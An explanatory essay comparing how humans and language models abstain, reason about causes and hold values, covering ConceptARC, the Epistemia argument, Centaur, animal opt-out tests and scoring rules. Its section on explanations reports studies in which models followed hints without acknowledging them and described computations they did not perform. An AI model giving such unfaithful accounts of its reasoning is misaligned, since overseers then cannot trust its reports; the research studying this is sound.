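# Comparing Humans and Language Models on Abstention, Causal Reasoning and Value-Sensitive Choice

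## What is being compared, and why is accuracy not enough?

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Psychologists and computer scientists now give them many of the tests once given only to people, and compare the two sets of answers. Most of these comparisons count correct answers. Fewer studies examine whether people and models reach their answers in the same way, and much of the dispute concerns three capacities: withholding an answer when unsure, reasoning about causes, and keeping to a value when doing so means giving something up.

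A puzzle from ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles, illustrates why it matters how a solver reaches an answer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two correct solutions to a puzzle whose grid is a single row of colours. One person's rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received the row with each colour written as a number, used a different rule. It found the numbers that occur least often, sorted them in ascending order and returned the second smallest.

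In an invented example, blue is numbered 1, red 2 and green 3. For the row blue, red, green, the person's rule gives red because red is in the middle, and Claude's rule gives red because 2 is the second smallest of three numbers that each occur once. If the last two cells are swapped, the person's rule gives green, but Claude's still gives red. Renumbering the colours could also change Claude's answer, even though the numbers are arbitrary labels.

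Over the whole set of puzzles, OpenAI's model o3 produced the correct grid slightly more often than people did (76% against 73%). Yet about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the concept the puzzle's designers intended. The share was about the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. These figures are rough because people saw pictures while the models received numbers, and because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. The team also did not test models released since then. When the three models received pictures instead of numbers, accuracy understated their grasp of the rules. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. Cognitive scientists call the observed score *performance* and the underlying ability *competence*, and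 in these tests performance was a poor guide to competence.

The later *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind and gave models ten test grids for each, where the original set has three. The highest average accuracy was 63%, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. That looks like a shaky grasp of the rules. Yet puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns inside the models even when their rules differed a good deal. A model can evidently answer inconsistently and still represent something general. The study tested no people, so nobody knows how they would do on the ten-grid standard. Both studies look for process-level evidence, which concerns how an answer came about rather than whether it was correct or resembled a human one.

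### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers developers set by training it on text. The network takes in a text, cut into words and fragments of words (tokens), and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model thereby defines the probability

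P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is one next-token prediction. After the words "The capital of Australia is", for instance, "Canberra" might receive a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05. The network returns such a list for any text at all, including a question that has no answer.

A prompt is the text a user supplies. After this first round of training, a model continues a prompt in a way typical of its training text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of instructions and good replies and on people's ratings of its answers, until it responds as an assistant would. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent capability gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation during use, rather than from larger models alone.

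Some of that extra computation goes into a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so the steps can improve the answer, but they may not accurately describe how the model reached it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It found two parallel computations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

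The same researchers found that, when writing rhyming verse, the model selected the rhyme word before it began the line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. The company was studying its own model, and it concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. Still, the example shows why we can't infer what a system does internally from the fact that developers trained it to predict the next token.

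### Three capacities in everyday life

Abstention means declining to answer, either by saying so or by choosing an opt-out when one is offered. For example, when a customer asks whether two medicines are safe together, a pharmacist may say that she does not know and look it up. To abstain well, she needs metacognition, which means monitoring her own knowledge and using the result to control what she does.

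People use causal reasoning when they see a barometer fall and expect rain, but know that pushing the needle down won't bring rain. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and so breaks the link between that variable and its usual causes. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, for example that it would not have rained if the air pressure had stayed high.

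An example of value-sensitive choice is a shopper deciding whether to return an extra ten euros she received in change. The stakes are the ten euros she would lose by returning the money. If she would return it no matter who made the mistake or how a friend described the situation to her, honesty is a value commitment for her, meaning a priority that stays stable across wordings and still guides her choice when following it means giving something up.

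An observer who sees only one response learns little in any of these cases. The pharmacist might say "I don't know" to every customer, and the shopper might return the money because a camera is recording.

### The argument for a deep difference

In December 2025 Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc argued that people and language models differ fundamentally in all three capacities, however similar their answers look. They divide judgment into seven stages and contrast people with models at each. In their account, people start from perception and social contact and parse a situation into meaningful parts, whereas a model starts from text and receives it as tokens. People also draw on memories and on an early grasp of physical objects and other minds, where a model has only statistical associations between words. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues find nothing in a model's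 calculations comparable to the emotions and goals that direct human judgment. Their claims about the remaining three stages, causality, metacognition and value, are especially strong.

On causality, they hold that a language model forms no causal hypotheses and has no causal model of the world. It relies on correlations, which may be spurious. They cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relations. They also claim that models lack metacognition entirely. In their account, nothing inside a model tracks uncertainty or likely error, and the sentence "I'm not sure" is simply more text. People can withhold judgment, while a model must always predict. On value, they maintain that models have no intrinsic preferences or values. They argue that training on human ratings changes what a model is likely to write but doesn't make it care about anything, and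 that a mistake has no consequences for the model.

They call the resulting condition *Epistemia*. Plausible wording replaces evaluation, and the user feels they know something that nobody has actually judged. They argue that the condition persists even when the answer is correct, because it depends on how the answer was produced. If they are right, no accuracy score could detect it.

The term comes from earlier work on news credibility. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, had three models rate 2,302 news sites and compared the results with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news outlets against set criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. They were also more likely to mark a reliable site as unreliable if it leaned to the right. In the published version, *The simulation of judgment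 in LLMs*, the team added non-experts, who followed the same procedure as the models, choosing criteria, retrieving content and justifying the rating. The outputs aligned even though the criteria differed. The team cautiously concluded that word associations could be influencing the models' ratings in ways that differ from reasoning about context. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc go considerably further, inferring from the difference in criteria that the models do not evaluate at all.

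Their article is a perspective, a paper that argues for a position, and it reports no new experiment. Their inference from next-token prediction to a lack of metacognition is also weaker than they make it sound. A network has to output tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know" instead of an answer. Whether something in the network registers ignorance and produces those words is an open question, and the output format doesn't settle it. They still have good reason to be suspicious, because the model learned the phrase from people who were reporting their own ignorance, which need not match the model's. Their evidence on causality is similarly inconclusive, since a language model could do worse on unfamiliar problems because its causal model is limited or because it has none.

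The authors do want experiments. They propose four kinds of test to complement the usual scores:

- Tests of managing uncertainty examine when and how a system expresses doubt, asks for missing information or refuses to answer.
- Tests of sensitivity to counterfactuals examine whether its conclusions follow interventions or merely surface associations.
- Tests of robustness when correlations break put the system in situations where the regularities of its training text no longer match the world.
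- Tests of knowing when abstention is right use tasks on which withholding judgment is the correct response.

Two of these concern abstention, two concern causes, and none concerns values. On values, the article only ends by calling for research into whether commitments emerge when something is at stake.

### What would count against each claim

The claims "no internal monitor" and "only correlations" can be tested, although part of the argument seems to rule this out. Epistemia is said to persist even when a model is accurate, well behaved and calibrated (meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right). Taken strictly, this would mean that no behaviour could count against the argument. But the two claims are about mechanism, and a mechanism has consequences that an experimenter can look for. The claims are also absolute, so one well-controlled counterexample in one model refutes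 them, while a model that fails a test leaves the question open for other models.

Each contrast also includes a claim about people. Testing that claim requires a human baseline, meaning responses from people who do the same task or a closely matched one, although a fair match is hard to arrange. If people relied on the same correlations as models, the contrast would be false even if the claim about models were true.

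If models lack metacognition entirely, a model's confidence (its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct) should predict its errors no better than an outsider could by reading the question. The comparison with an outsider is necessary because obscure names and long calculations are hard for almost everyone, so a model could express doubt in suitable places just by having learned which questions look difficult. An internal signal would count against the claim if it predicted which of several equally difficult-looking questions this particular model would get wrong, and if strengthening or weakening the signal changed how often the model abstained. Both are needed because prediction alone would be evidence of monitoring, and metacognition also requires control. If further training merely made a model write "I'm not sure" more often, that would not show whether it has metacognition.

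Testing the claim that models rely on correlations alone requires pairs of problems with identical correlations but different causes. For example, a lamp and a pump always come on together. In one story the lamp triggers the pump, and in the other a timer starts both. Then someone switches the lamp on by hand. A reasoner who uses the causal structure expects the pump to start only in the first story, whereas one who knows only the correlation expects the same outcome in both. If the claim is true, models' answers to the two stories should not differ systematically, and models should do badly whenever the right answer contradicts a familiar association. Answers that differ in the right direction would count against the claim, provided they do so across many invented set-ups for which the training text contains no ready answer. The wording also matters, because a verb like "triggers" might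 let a model answer correctly without reasoning about causes.

Finally, if models have no values, their choices should depend on how the question is phrased. Reordering the options or rewording the dilemma should change the answer, and any apparent priority should give way when it conflicts with another of the model's goals, such as finishing its task. A priority that survived all of these changes would count against the claim that models have no value commitments. It would not quite refute the claim that they have no *intrinsic* ones, because a defender of that claim could answer that developers had put the priority there. A critic could reply that people owe many of their values to their upbringing. Experiments can establish whether a priority is stable and whether it holds when it conflicts with other goals, but they can't settle this dispute, which is about what makes a value one's own.

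## How can a test show the way an answer was produced?

Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions, and a surface cue, such as a familiar phrase, points to the right option in 80 of them. One respondent always follows the cue. Another ignores it, works out the cause and gets it right 80% of the time. Both score about 80. The tester then writes 100 new questions in which the cue points to the right option only 20 times. The first respondent now scores 20, while the second still scores about 80.

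| | Cue follower | Cause tracker |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 80 questions where the cue is right | 80 | 64 |
| First test, 20 questions where the cue is wrong | 0 | 16 |
| First test, total | 80 | 80 |
| New test, 20 questions where the cue is right | 20 | 16 |
| New test, 80 questions where the cue is wrong | 0 | 64 |
| New test, total | 20 | 80 |

The tracker's numbers are averages that assume the cue doesn't affect how reliably the tracker finds the cause. The 20 questions in the first test where cue and cause disagree already provided evidence of the difference between the two strategies, but the total score doesn't show it. Real respondents also tend to mix the strategies, so 20 questions are a weak basis for judging how they produce their answers.

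This is why Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider agreement with human answers necessary but insufficient. Experimenters have four main ways to learn more than a total score shows. They can give people and models the same task, fit the same equation to both sets of answers, change a single feature of the questions, or alter the activity inside a network.

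### Giving both groups the same task

If people and models receive different questions or instructions, those differences alone may explain any gap between their answers. A matched task removes that explanation. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Of these, 278 saw the headlines alone and 244 saw them with an AI-generated credibility label. Models responded within the same experimental framework, so the researchers could compare both the ratings and how far the label shifted them in each group. Even an identical shift could have different causes, because a person might trust whoever issued the label while a model might echo its wording.

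The news study by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, also matched the steps leading up to the answer. In its main comparison, six models classified 2,286 English-language news sites from the text of their homepages. Most verdicts agreed with NewsGuard's, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about a third of the sites that NewsGuard rates reliable.

The team also compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 Italian-speaking adults who were not experts. The adults and the model first chose five of six criteria for judging a news site and ranked them. They then looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each chosen criterion and decided whether it was reliable. The team could compare verdicts on 27 sites.

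Nearly all the people and models ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently placed ownership transparency (whether a site discloses its owner and funders) in its top three, but people rarely chose it and often put it last. They gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The team takes this difference as a sign that similar outputs can come from different processes.

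The results only partly support that reading. The models' verdicts resembled those of NewsGuard's experts, but the human rankings came from lay people, whose verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini rejected 77% of the sites that the lay participants considered reliable. The models and the lay participants therefore differed in their verdicts as well as their rankings. Professional fact-checkers also look for ownership transparency, so on this point the model resembled the experts in its criteria too. To show that the same verdicts can rest on different criteria, the team would have needed rankings from NewsGuard's analysts. Both groups also ranked the criteria before they judged any site, so the rankings record what each group called important, which may not be what influenced its verdicts.

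### Fitting one equation to both sets of answers

A researcher can estimate what influenced the answers by fitting a small mathematical model to them. In the example of the cue and the cause, let C be +1 if the causal evidence favours option A and −1 if it favours option B, and let S be +1 or −1 in the same way for the surface cue. A simple equation then gives the probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·C + s·S)).

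The weights c and s measure how strongly each kind of evidence affects the answer. If both are zero, the respondent is guessing and P(A) is 0.5. The cause tracker has s = 0 and c ≈ 1.39, so it is right 80% of the time. The cue follower has c = 0 and a very large s. The researcher finds the weights that make each group's answers most probable, then compares the weights across groups.

The comparison can also show that a person and a model weigh evidence similarly even when their scores differ. Suppose a person has the weights c = 1.5 and s = 0.5, and a model has c = 3 and s = 1. On the first test they would score about 85 and 96. Both give the cause three times the weight of the cue, and the model scores higher only because it is more consistent.

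Fitting an equation can thus show that two groups with equal scores weigh the evidence differently. This works only if the cue and the cause point to different answers on some of the questions. If they always agreed, the researcher could estimate the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately. The equation must also predict both groups' answers to questions that the researcher left out of the fitting, because the weights mean little if the equation describes one group badly. If the weights match, the groups respond to the evidence in the same proportions, but they may do so through quite different steps. Studies of causal reasoning use the same approach, with a small network of causes in place of the two weights.

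### Changing one feature of the question

Reversing the cue changes a feature that should not affect the answer. If a respondent's score stays the same, it was not relying on that cue, although it may rely on another that the tester overlooked. A lower score is harder to interpret because the new questions may be stranger or more difficult. One remedy is a third version with no cue. A respondent that relies on the cue would have to guess on this version and would score about 50, so a score of 20 after the reversal suggests that the respondent was following the cue.

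The tester can also remove a feature that should matter. If the answers stay the same, the respondent was not relying on it. Loru and colleagues did this by giving models a news site's web address without its content. They measured agreement with the experts by an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses sites or raises false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79.

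The homepage apparently added little, especially for GPT-4o mini. The models may have recalled what their training text contained about each outlet, as the team also suggests. But a person who knows a newspaper well could also judge it from its name, and most people would still call that a judgment. Given this result, a correct verdict does not show that the model assessed the page. Invented news sites would better test whether models can assess a page, because nobody has prior knowledge of them.

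### Acting on a model's internal activity

As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can search these for traces of a particular feature. For example, they might average the activations over many texts in which the cue points to option A, do the same for texts in which it points to option B, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a vector v that marks the cue's direction inside the network. In activation steering, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations h while the model is answering:

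h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and the sign of the push. If the model relies on the cue, a positive α should shift its answers towards A and a negative α towards B, even though the text hasn't changed. If it registers the cue without using it, its answers should hardly move. Erasing the trace altogether should leave the cue follower guessing, so that it scores about 50 on either test, while the cause tracker stays at about 80.

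An intervention can therefore show that a network uses a signal rather than merely containing it. Similar patterns of activity, such as those that Mondorf and colleagues found for related ConceptARC puzzles, cannot show this by themselves. A strong push in any direction may disrupt a network, so researchers need to compare the effect of v with that of random vectors of the same length and check that unrelated answers don't change. If the intervention has no effect, the conclusion is weaker, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

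Researchers have steered a model's confidence signals in this way to see whether it then abstains more or less often. They can't intervene as precisely in people, because brain stimulation affects a great many cells at once. Steering can therefore show what a signal does in a model, but a claim that people use a similar process needs other evidence.

### Does predicting human choices show human-like processing?

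Marcel Binz and his research group built the language model Centaur to predict what people do in psychological experiments. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta lets others download and modify, and trained it further on written records of 160 experiments, which contain over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In one experiment, according to The New York Times (2025), volunteers steered a spaceship in search of treasure. Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of the 160 experiments.

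The group published the work in *Nature* in 2025 and presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people remember, learn and decide. An earlier draft had called it the first true unified model of human cognition, and Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that the published version softens this claim. The disputed inference, which *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) attributes to Centaur's developers, is that a model which replicates human behaviour shares something with the mechanisms of human thought.

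Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody had severely tested Centaur. They argue that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes to a task. A *Science* news report, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, gives two examples. In tests of short-term memory, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. It could also be induced to give a reaction time of one millisecond. The memory result is more damaging, because the length of a list should affect anything that remembers as people do. The reaction time is only a number the model wrote and doesn't measure how long it took to respond.

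Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took information away instead. They chose the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. In one of them, people learned by trial and error which trees grow well in which garden, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Centaur normally reads the instructions and then a record of each round, including what the person saw, pressed and earned. Liu and Ding tested three altered versions:

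- The first left out the instructions and kept the record.
- The second left out everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.
- The third kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the key J.

They scored each version by summing −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability Centaur gave to the key the person pressed. A choice to which Centaur gave 80% adds 0.22 and one to which it gave 50% adds 0.69, so a lower sum means better predictions. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the tasks when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and exploits statistical cues, which could include people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

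The order to choose J is the least convincing part of this evidence. Centaur is meant to predict what people do, so if the record shows someone pressing other keys, it should disregard the order. The test that left only the key presses is stronger evidence. Key presses carry no information about trees or gardens, so any success with them must come from patterns in the sequence. Those patterns are real facts about human behaviour, but a system can use them without doing the task. Still, Centaur predicted people significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was making some use of the rest of the text. Liu and Ding stress that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

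Orr and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would hold even if Centaur passed every such test. A theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories of events becoming more available as time passes. Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if its training data contained it. We therefore can't infer from its success which mechanisms people have, and if it had failed, nobody would know which idea about the mind to give up. Orr and colleagues also note that Centaur and people did different tasks. In one experiment, people watched colours appear on a screen and had to press a key for one colour but not for another. Centaur read a transcript with reaction times in milliseconds, a version that nobody has given to people.

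The developers' own results answer part of this. In one experiment, people playing economic games had to predict the choices of other players, some human and some artificial. Given the same task, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human players' choices but only 35% of the artificial players' choices. The original participants had also predicted the human players better. The trained model therefore doesn't predict every kind of behavior equally well. But this doesn't answer the objection from Orr and colleagues, which is about what the same network could have learned from other data.

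The developers also reported that Centaur's internal activity predicts people's brain activity better than Llama's does. Orr and colleagues reply that a brain and a model working on the same task will both reflect the task, so the two can correlate without sharing a mechanism.

Binz has defended Centaur as a tool that researchers could use to try out experiments before running them on people, or to develop new theories. To demonstrate its use, his group looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler model of decision-making missed, then revised the simpler model accordingly. The revised version suggested that people combine several rules of thumb instead of weighing up all the evidence. Centaur contributed to this explanation, but the explanation itself lies in the simpler model. The group appears not to have published a formal reply to its critics. It had not answered questions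 about Liu and Ding's findings when Hughes reported on them for Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*.

Centaur's record is good evidence that human choices in these experiments follow regularities a network can learn, but weak evidence that the network produces those choices the way people do. Its recall of 256 digits is direct evidence against a shared process for memory.

### Can an explanation reveal the process?

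A respondent's explanation of how they reached an answer, or the chain of thought that a model writes, may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually determined the answer. For example, Claude said that it had carried the 1, but its internal activity showed a different calculation.

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length before answering acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. Someone reading the other explanations would have found reasons for the answer but no sign that the hint had influenced it.

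Researchers can also alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests in which they cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it to see whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that text. The results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The paper cites one comparison in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without that training, but the comparison used only one type of hint and one set of multiple-choice questions.

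*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also collects mixed findings. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Both can be true because a model may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down intermediate results, yet able to follow a hint without writing anything about it. A chain of thought can also be essential to an answer and still omit one of the influences on it. This is a particular concern for dilemmas about values, because many require little calculation and the model therefore has little need for the text it writes.

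An explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factor a model called decisive and check whether its answer changes as the explanation implies. For example, if a model's explanation is that it rated a news site untrustworthy because the site names no owner, researchers can add an owner and ask again. It would count against the explanation if the rating stayed the same. A different rating would confirm that ownership affects the rating, but not whether something the explanation left out, such as the site's politics, also does.

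People's accounts of their own choices have similar gaps. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that the position could have influenced them. In later experiments on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred a face they had not chosen.

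The stocking experiment works like the hint test, with position taking the place of the hint. Unfaithful explanations therefore don't distinguish models from people. Researchers would have to give people and models the same questions with the same hints to find out which explain themselves less reliably. Unfaithful explanations may also affect the ConceptARC results, because Beger and colleagues relied on the rules that people and models stated. A solver that produces a correct grid but states a wrong rule may have used a wrong rule, or may have used a good one and described it badly.

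## How do psychologists test whether someone knows when not to answer?

People's explanations of their own answers are unreliable, and animals can't explain theirs. Psychologists who study animals therefore look for signs of uncertainty in an animal's behavior. They give the animal a task that is sometimes too hard and let it skip trials. If the animal can tell when it doesn't know, it should mainly skip the trials it would otherwise get wrong.

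J. David Smith and colleagues reported the first such opt-out test in 1995, with a bottlenose dolphin. Hampton (2009) describes the procedure in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. The dolphin heard a tone and had to choose the left paddle if it was at 2,100 Hz, or the right paddle if it was lower, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. Once the dolphin had learned this task, the researchers added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with an easy one at 1,200 Hz. The dolphin rarely chose this paddle after low tones, but chose it more often as the tones neared 2,100 Hz.

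### Self-monitoring or learned avoidance?

The dolphin could have done this without monitoring itself. Tones just below 2,100 Hz often led to errors and no reward, so it may have learned to press the third paddle for tones in that range. Similarly, someone who has failed at every crossword clue about cricket can skip the next one without searching their memory.

Hampton calls such cues public because an outsider could use them equally well. In his example, a friend asks a psychologist whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. She can say yes because she is an expert, and the friend could have predicted that answer. But if a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to search her memory, which nobody else can do for her.

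One control is to change the stimuli. Hampton suggests moving the dolphin to a new range, with a target of 3,100 Hz and lower tones starting at 2,200 Hz. A dolphin that monitors its own uncertainty should immediately start skipping tones near 3,100 Hz. One that had learned to avoid a range of tones would have to relearn which ones to skip, and might at first skip those near 2,200 Hz, even though they are now the easiest to tell from the target.

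Testing with new stimuli doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. Animals often hesitate over hard choices, as this dolphin did, and it could have learned to choose the third paddle whenever it had been hesitating. It may also have chosen the third paddle on hard tones because, unlike easy ones, they produced no strong urge to go left or right that would compete with the third response. The experimenter can exclude both explanations by offering the option to decline before the animal sees the test.

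*Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) used both controls. In the test, a monkey had to pick out an image it had seen before a delay. Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkeys did better than chance but still made mistakes. On some trials, the monkey could accept or decline the test after the delay, before the test images appeared. If it accepted and chose correctly, it received a favourite food. If it declined, it always received a less attractive one. On other trials, it had to take the test.

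The forced trials let Hampton check whether the monkeys were declining at random. If they had been, they would have been equally accurate on accepted and forced tests, but they were more accurate on the tests they had accepted. They also declined more often after longer waits, and they declined the great majority of tests when Hampton had shown no image. The images changed every day, so the monkeys couldn't have learned which ones to avoid.

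An outsider could also have predicted the results for long waits and missing images, because anyone watching could see both. The difference between accepted and forced tests is better evidence, since it appeared before Hampton began to vary the wait. Even so, a monkey might have noticed whether it was alert or distracted, perhaps from its own posture, instead of checking its memory. Hampton thinks this explanation is unlikely, because it would also have to account for why the monkeys declined when there was no image to remember. He tentatively concluded that the monkeys were probably consulting their memories, but that simpler explanations were still possible for most other animal studies.

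Later work strengthened the evidence for metacognition in rhesus monkeys. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) found that six monkeys transferred their use of the decline option to three new kinds of test. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the wait before the test and at the test. Hampton (2019) had become more confident that some monkey metacognition rests on introspection. Pigeons, however, had not reliably passed such tests when he reviewed the field in 2009.

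Other researchers have let animals bet on their answers or look for more information. Nate Kornell and colleagues had monkeys stake tokens after answering but before learning whether they were right. The monkeys staked more after correct answers, and still did so when the task changed from perception to memory. But they also took longer over wrong answers, so they could have based their bets on their own speed. In another test, monkeys that had not seen which tube held food tended to bend down and look before choosing, while those that had seen usually chose at once.

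Researchers have since adapted the opt-out test for language models. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adjusts for visible signs of a question's difficulty because models might otherwise use those signs to pass, as the dolphin may have done.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

A respondent who can judge its chances still has to decide how good they must be. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs c points and abstaining earns nothing. If p is the probability of being right, the average score from answering is

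p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c.

This is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points (c = 3), the threshold for answering is 3/4, or 0.75. When the chance of being right is p = 0.8, answering gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At p = 0.6, the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, but answering loses 0.6 points on average, because 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

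| Cost of an error (c) | Answer only if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

When a test scores wrong answers and blanks alike, any chance of being right justifies a guess, whether the test taker is a person or a language model. The SAT, an American university entrance test, for years deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. This put the threshold for answering at 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing neither gained nor lost points on average.

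The threshold changes if abstaining also earns a reward. If a monkey gets two pellets for a correct answer, none for an error and one for declining the test, accepting earns it 2p pellets on average, where p is its probability of answering correctly. It should accept only if p is above 0.5.

The rule is best for someone who wants the highest average score. A person who hates losing might reasonably want better odds before answering. So might a pharmacist, although the rule can cover her case by setting a very large penalty for errors. If one dangerous mistake outweighs 99 useful answers, she should be at least 99% sure before she answers.

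### How good is the respondent's confidence?

The rule uses the true probability of being right, but respondents have only their confidence to go on. The quality of that confidence depends on its calibration, meaning how closely it matches the actual rate of correct answers, and its discrimination, meaning how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla each answer ten questions and get six right. They state their confidence in every answer and use the 0.75 threshold to decide which to hand in.

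| | Confidence and results | Discrimination (AUROC) | Score with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% on all ten, six right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 90% on six, all right; 80% on four, all wrong | 1 | −6 |
| Carla | 80% on five, four right; 40% on five, two right | 0.71 | 1 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her choose between questions, so she hands in nothing. Ben is badly overconfident and hands in everything. Carla is also perfectly calibrated, and she can partly tell her better answers from her worse ones.

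AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Carla's six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so her AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 ≈ 0.71.

Ben's problem is easier to fix than Ana's. If he learned that his 80% answers tend to be wrong, he could raise his cutoff to 85% and score 6, but no cutoff would help Ana.

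AUROC can mislead when groups differ in ability, because right and wrong answers are usually easier to tell apart on an easy task. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to deal with this. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of thing, such as 2,100 Hz tones and lower ones. A d′ of zero means they can't distinguish them at all. Researchers first measure how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence used all the evidence behind each answer, would need to separate them equally well.

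If a person's d′ and meta-d′ are both 2, their confidence ratings distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones as well as their performance allows. If meta-d′ is only 1, the ratings don't reflect some of the evidence that guided the answers. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ therefore allows a fairer comparison between, for example, a person who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time.

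The method assumes that the evidence follows a particular statistical distribution, and it suits choices between two categories better than open questions such as who composed a symphony. *No Special K!* (2007) applies a related analysis to SAT questions, with a penalty of either 0.25 or 4 points for each error. In this analysis, people have to distinguish their own right answers from their wrong ones.

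### Letting people leave questions blank

An adult can say "I don't know", but that doesn't show what they would have answered. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, therefore gave people the same questions twice. In the first experiment, 71 students took a 60-question general-knowledge test, with questions such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some had to recall the answers and others chose from five options. On the first pass they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate how likely each answer was to be right. On the second pass they could skip questions. A correct answer earned one shekel, and an error cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other.

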